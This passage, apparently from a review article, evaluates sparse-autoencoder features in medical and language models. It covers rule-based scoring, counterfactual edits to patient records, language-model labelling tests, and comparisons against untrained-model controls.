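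For every feature, a search procedure looked for a short rule that predicts when the feature is active, such as "the diagnosis is appendicitis and the patient is 30 or younger". Rules could use the diagnosis, its date and source, the patient's age and sex, and other diagnoses in the history. Antal and colleagues scored the rules on new participants with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

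where TP and TN count the events that the rule correctly marks as active and inactive, and FP and FN count its false alarms and misses. A perfect rule scores 1 and a useless one about 0. If a feature is active at 50 of 1,000 events, and a rule picks 50 events of which 40 are right, the score is 0.79. The published version gives strong activations more weight.

They ran the same test on the original coordinates and on principal components, counting each as active only when its value was extreme. For random directions and a learned dictionary (another way to find sparse features), they kept the largest values at each event.

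| Units tested | Median rule score | Score exceeded by the best tenth | Variance explained by the active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.751 | 0.913 | 19.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.699 | 1.000 | 99.8% |
| Principal components | 0.636 | 0.828 | 21.4% |
| Learned dictionary | 0.300 | 0.764 | 92.5% |
| Random directions | 0.220 | 0.576 | 32.8% |

The numbered dimensions had the highest median score, and the ranking is the same without the extra weight for strong activations. This is some of the most direct evidence for the coordinate claim in any of these models, but it supports only a weak version of that claim. A rule may list the diagnoses that activate a unit most, so a coordinate that responds to a dozen unrelated diagnoses can still score well. The test also ignores everything below the threshold, so it can't show that a coordinate tracks a property such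 as age over its whole range.

The axes seem to matter somewhat. Principal components, which are a rotation of the same embeddings, scored lower than the original coordinates with the same kind of threshold. The random directions scored far lower still, but they were selected differently, so that gap is hard to interpret. Applying the coordinates' thresholds to randomly rotated embeddings would be a cleaner test. Any advantage of the original axes could come from the training algorithm, a variant of Adam.

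One might still prefer the autoencoder because its active features reproduce the embedding almost perfectly, while the extreme coordinates alone lose about 80% of the variance (last column). Using all the coordinates loses nothing but leaves 256 active numbers to interpret for every event. The autoencoder's features were also fairly unstable, with 36.8% recurring in all three training runs. Its matching criteria differ from those for FlatASCEND, so this doesn't show that it is more stable than FlatASCEND.

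### Does a feature add anything to the diagnosis?

Of the 7,167 features active often enough to test, 2,037 simply mark a diagnosis. Their median rule score is 1.00, a perfect match with ground truth, but the diagnosis is also the model's input. The median is lower, at 0.51, for features that combine a diagnosis with the patient's other illnesses, and 0.32 for those that also depend on the order of the illnesses.

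A feature for a diagnosis also inherits whatever usually accompanies that diagnosis. To separate the two, Antal and colleagues calculated how common a context b, such as a second illness, would be if the feature responded to the diagnoses alone:

Q(b) = Σ_t π_t B_t(b),

where π_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on diagnosis t, and B_t(b) is how often that context accompanies diagnosis t in the whole cohort. One feature has 98.6% of its activation on acid reflux. From its diagnoses alone, 31.2% of the activation should come from patients who also have inflammation of the stomach or duodenum. The actual figure is 99.6%, so the feature represents the combination.

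They confirmed this by editing records. Adding the stomach diagnosis to the histories of 128 reflux patients activated the feature in 98.4% of them. Only 42 of the 128 records had an earlier stomach diagnosis to delete. Deleting it lowered the activation rate across all 128 from 100% to 68%, which implies that the feature switched off in 41 of those 42.

Another feature responds to appendicitis in younger people. Moving the event to age 60 switched it off in all 51 records tested, and moving an older patient's event to age 20 switched it on in 96.1% of 128 records. The model receives dates, including the date of birth, but no ages, so it must work out age from the dates. A third feature responds to events dated 1 July. Self-reported diagnoses account for 98.6% of its activation, and 1 July appears to be the date filled in when the real one was unknown, so the feature probably doesn't represent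 a summer illness.

Adding the direction of the reflux feature, the appendicitis feature or a springtime asthma feature to the embedding raised the model's score for the matching diagnosis, which is consistent with the use claim. The score also rose at events where the patient had a different diagnosis, so the directions' effect is not limited to the contexts their descriptions suggest.

### Ten features from a medical scan

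A scan doesn't come with a code for each organ, so a feature that responds to kidneys can't simply be repeating a code from the input. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two image models' embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images. BiomedParse specialises in medical images, and DINOv3 is a general-purpose transformer.

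The reconstructions had an R² of up to 0.941 for BiomedParse and 0.841 for DINOv3. On tasks such as recognising which part of the body an image shows, classifiers that used only ten features kept 87.8% of the full BiomedParse embedding's AUC and 82.4% of DINOv3's. Like the retention figures for the wearable-sensor models, these percentages overstate the result, because chance alone gives an AUC of 0.5. The full BiomedParse embedding has an AUC of 0.907 and the ten features reach about 0.80, so they still keep 73% of the AUC above chance. For DINOv3 the share is 61%.

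Wesp and colleagues labeled features using MedGemma, a medical language model that also accepts images. For each feature, they gave it five strongly activating images and had it write a description. A separate run of the model was given the same images and five descriptions to choose from. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 of 100 expected by chance.

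This test is lenient. It used the 100 features whose top images were most consistent in which organs they showed, and the wrong answers described other features, which often respond to a different part of the body. The judge also saw the same five images as the writer, so it could choose a description that fit those images even if the feature responds to something else in other images.

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version. They trained autoencoders on a convolutional network's embeddings of abdominal CT scans and on transformer embeddings of the accompanying radiology reports and laboratory results. A language model described each feature from 20 patients with high activation and 20 with little or none. Using only the description, it then sorted a new, shuffled set of 40 patients into these two groups. A feature counted as interpretable if at least 75%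 of the answers were right, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts. Of the features from reports, 88.6% passed, compared with 52.5% of those from scans, which the language model judged by reading the matching reports.

Holland and colleagues also checked whether features predicted diseases recorded one to four years later. Of 4,285 features, 397 had at least one clear association, for a total of 4,463. Only 1,198 (26.8%) remained after they adjusted for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol and up to ten other features. A feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations. Feature I87, from the scans, kept 52 of 96, the most of any feature, even though nobody has fully worked out what it represents.

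### Good labels from untrained models

Even a stricter labelling test does not show whether training produced the features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They used a language model to write a description of each feature, then to judge whether the words marked in a passage were those where the feature was active.

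In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. Scores fell almost to chance in a further control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the labelling procedure did not cause the overlap.

The likely explanation is that a network with random weights still treats the same word in much the same way each time, so the autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word, and a description such as "the word 'river'" is accurate. Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating the entropy of each feature's activation over different words, which is zero if a single word accounts for all the activation. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. FlatASCEND's features also spread over more codes in deeper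 layers, which would be evidence of learned structure if a random copy of FlatASCEND didn't show it too.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Autoencoders with random feature directions or random activation patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. When probes used a few of their features, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The gap between learned features and random directions was much larger in the rule test in *TRAIL-UKB* (0.699 against 0.220), but its random directions are a different baseline from the randomised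 autoencoders.

These results weaken the case for inferring learned structure from a feature's good label. As Heap and colleagues note, they don't show that trained models lack such structure. Agreement with measured values can still be evidence for it if features from an untrained copy of the model agree less well. In the protein study *InterPLM* (2024), many features from the trained model matched biological annotations from the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites. With random weights, no features matched these annotations, but hundreds still matched individual amino acids, which the model receives as input and doesn't have to learn.

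Of the four clinical studies, only that of Wesp and colleagues reports this control. They trained autoencoders on the embeddings of an untrained copy of BiomedParse and reconstructed them with an R² of up to 0.915, nearly as high as for the trained model. But the resulting features identified anatomy with an AUC of only 0.606 to 0.651, compared with about 0.82 for the best features from the trained model. This is good evidence that training put anatomical information into the embeddings. The evidence for single features is weaker. They scored how consistently a feature's top images showed the same few organs, and the range for the trained BiomedParse (0.036 to 0.394) overlaps with that for the untrained copy (0.038 to 0.202), while DINOv3's is clearly higher (0.356 to 0.714). They left the untrained model out of the labelling test because its features lacked meaningful structure. Judging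 by the language-model results, that is the one test in which an untrained model might have done surprisingly well.

The untrained control matters most where the ground truth is part of the input. An untrained copy of FlatASCEND would probably also yield features for single codes, and an untrained copy of the UK Biobank transformer would probably yield features for single diagnoses. *Glyph*'s laboratory features include several for low albumin, a value that its laboratory model receives directly. The appendicitis feature is harder to explain without training, because it depends on an age that isn't given directly in the input. But attention with random weights also mixes the date of birth with the date of the event, so an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the model might find a cruder version of the same feature.
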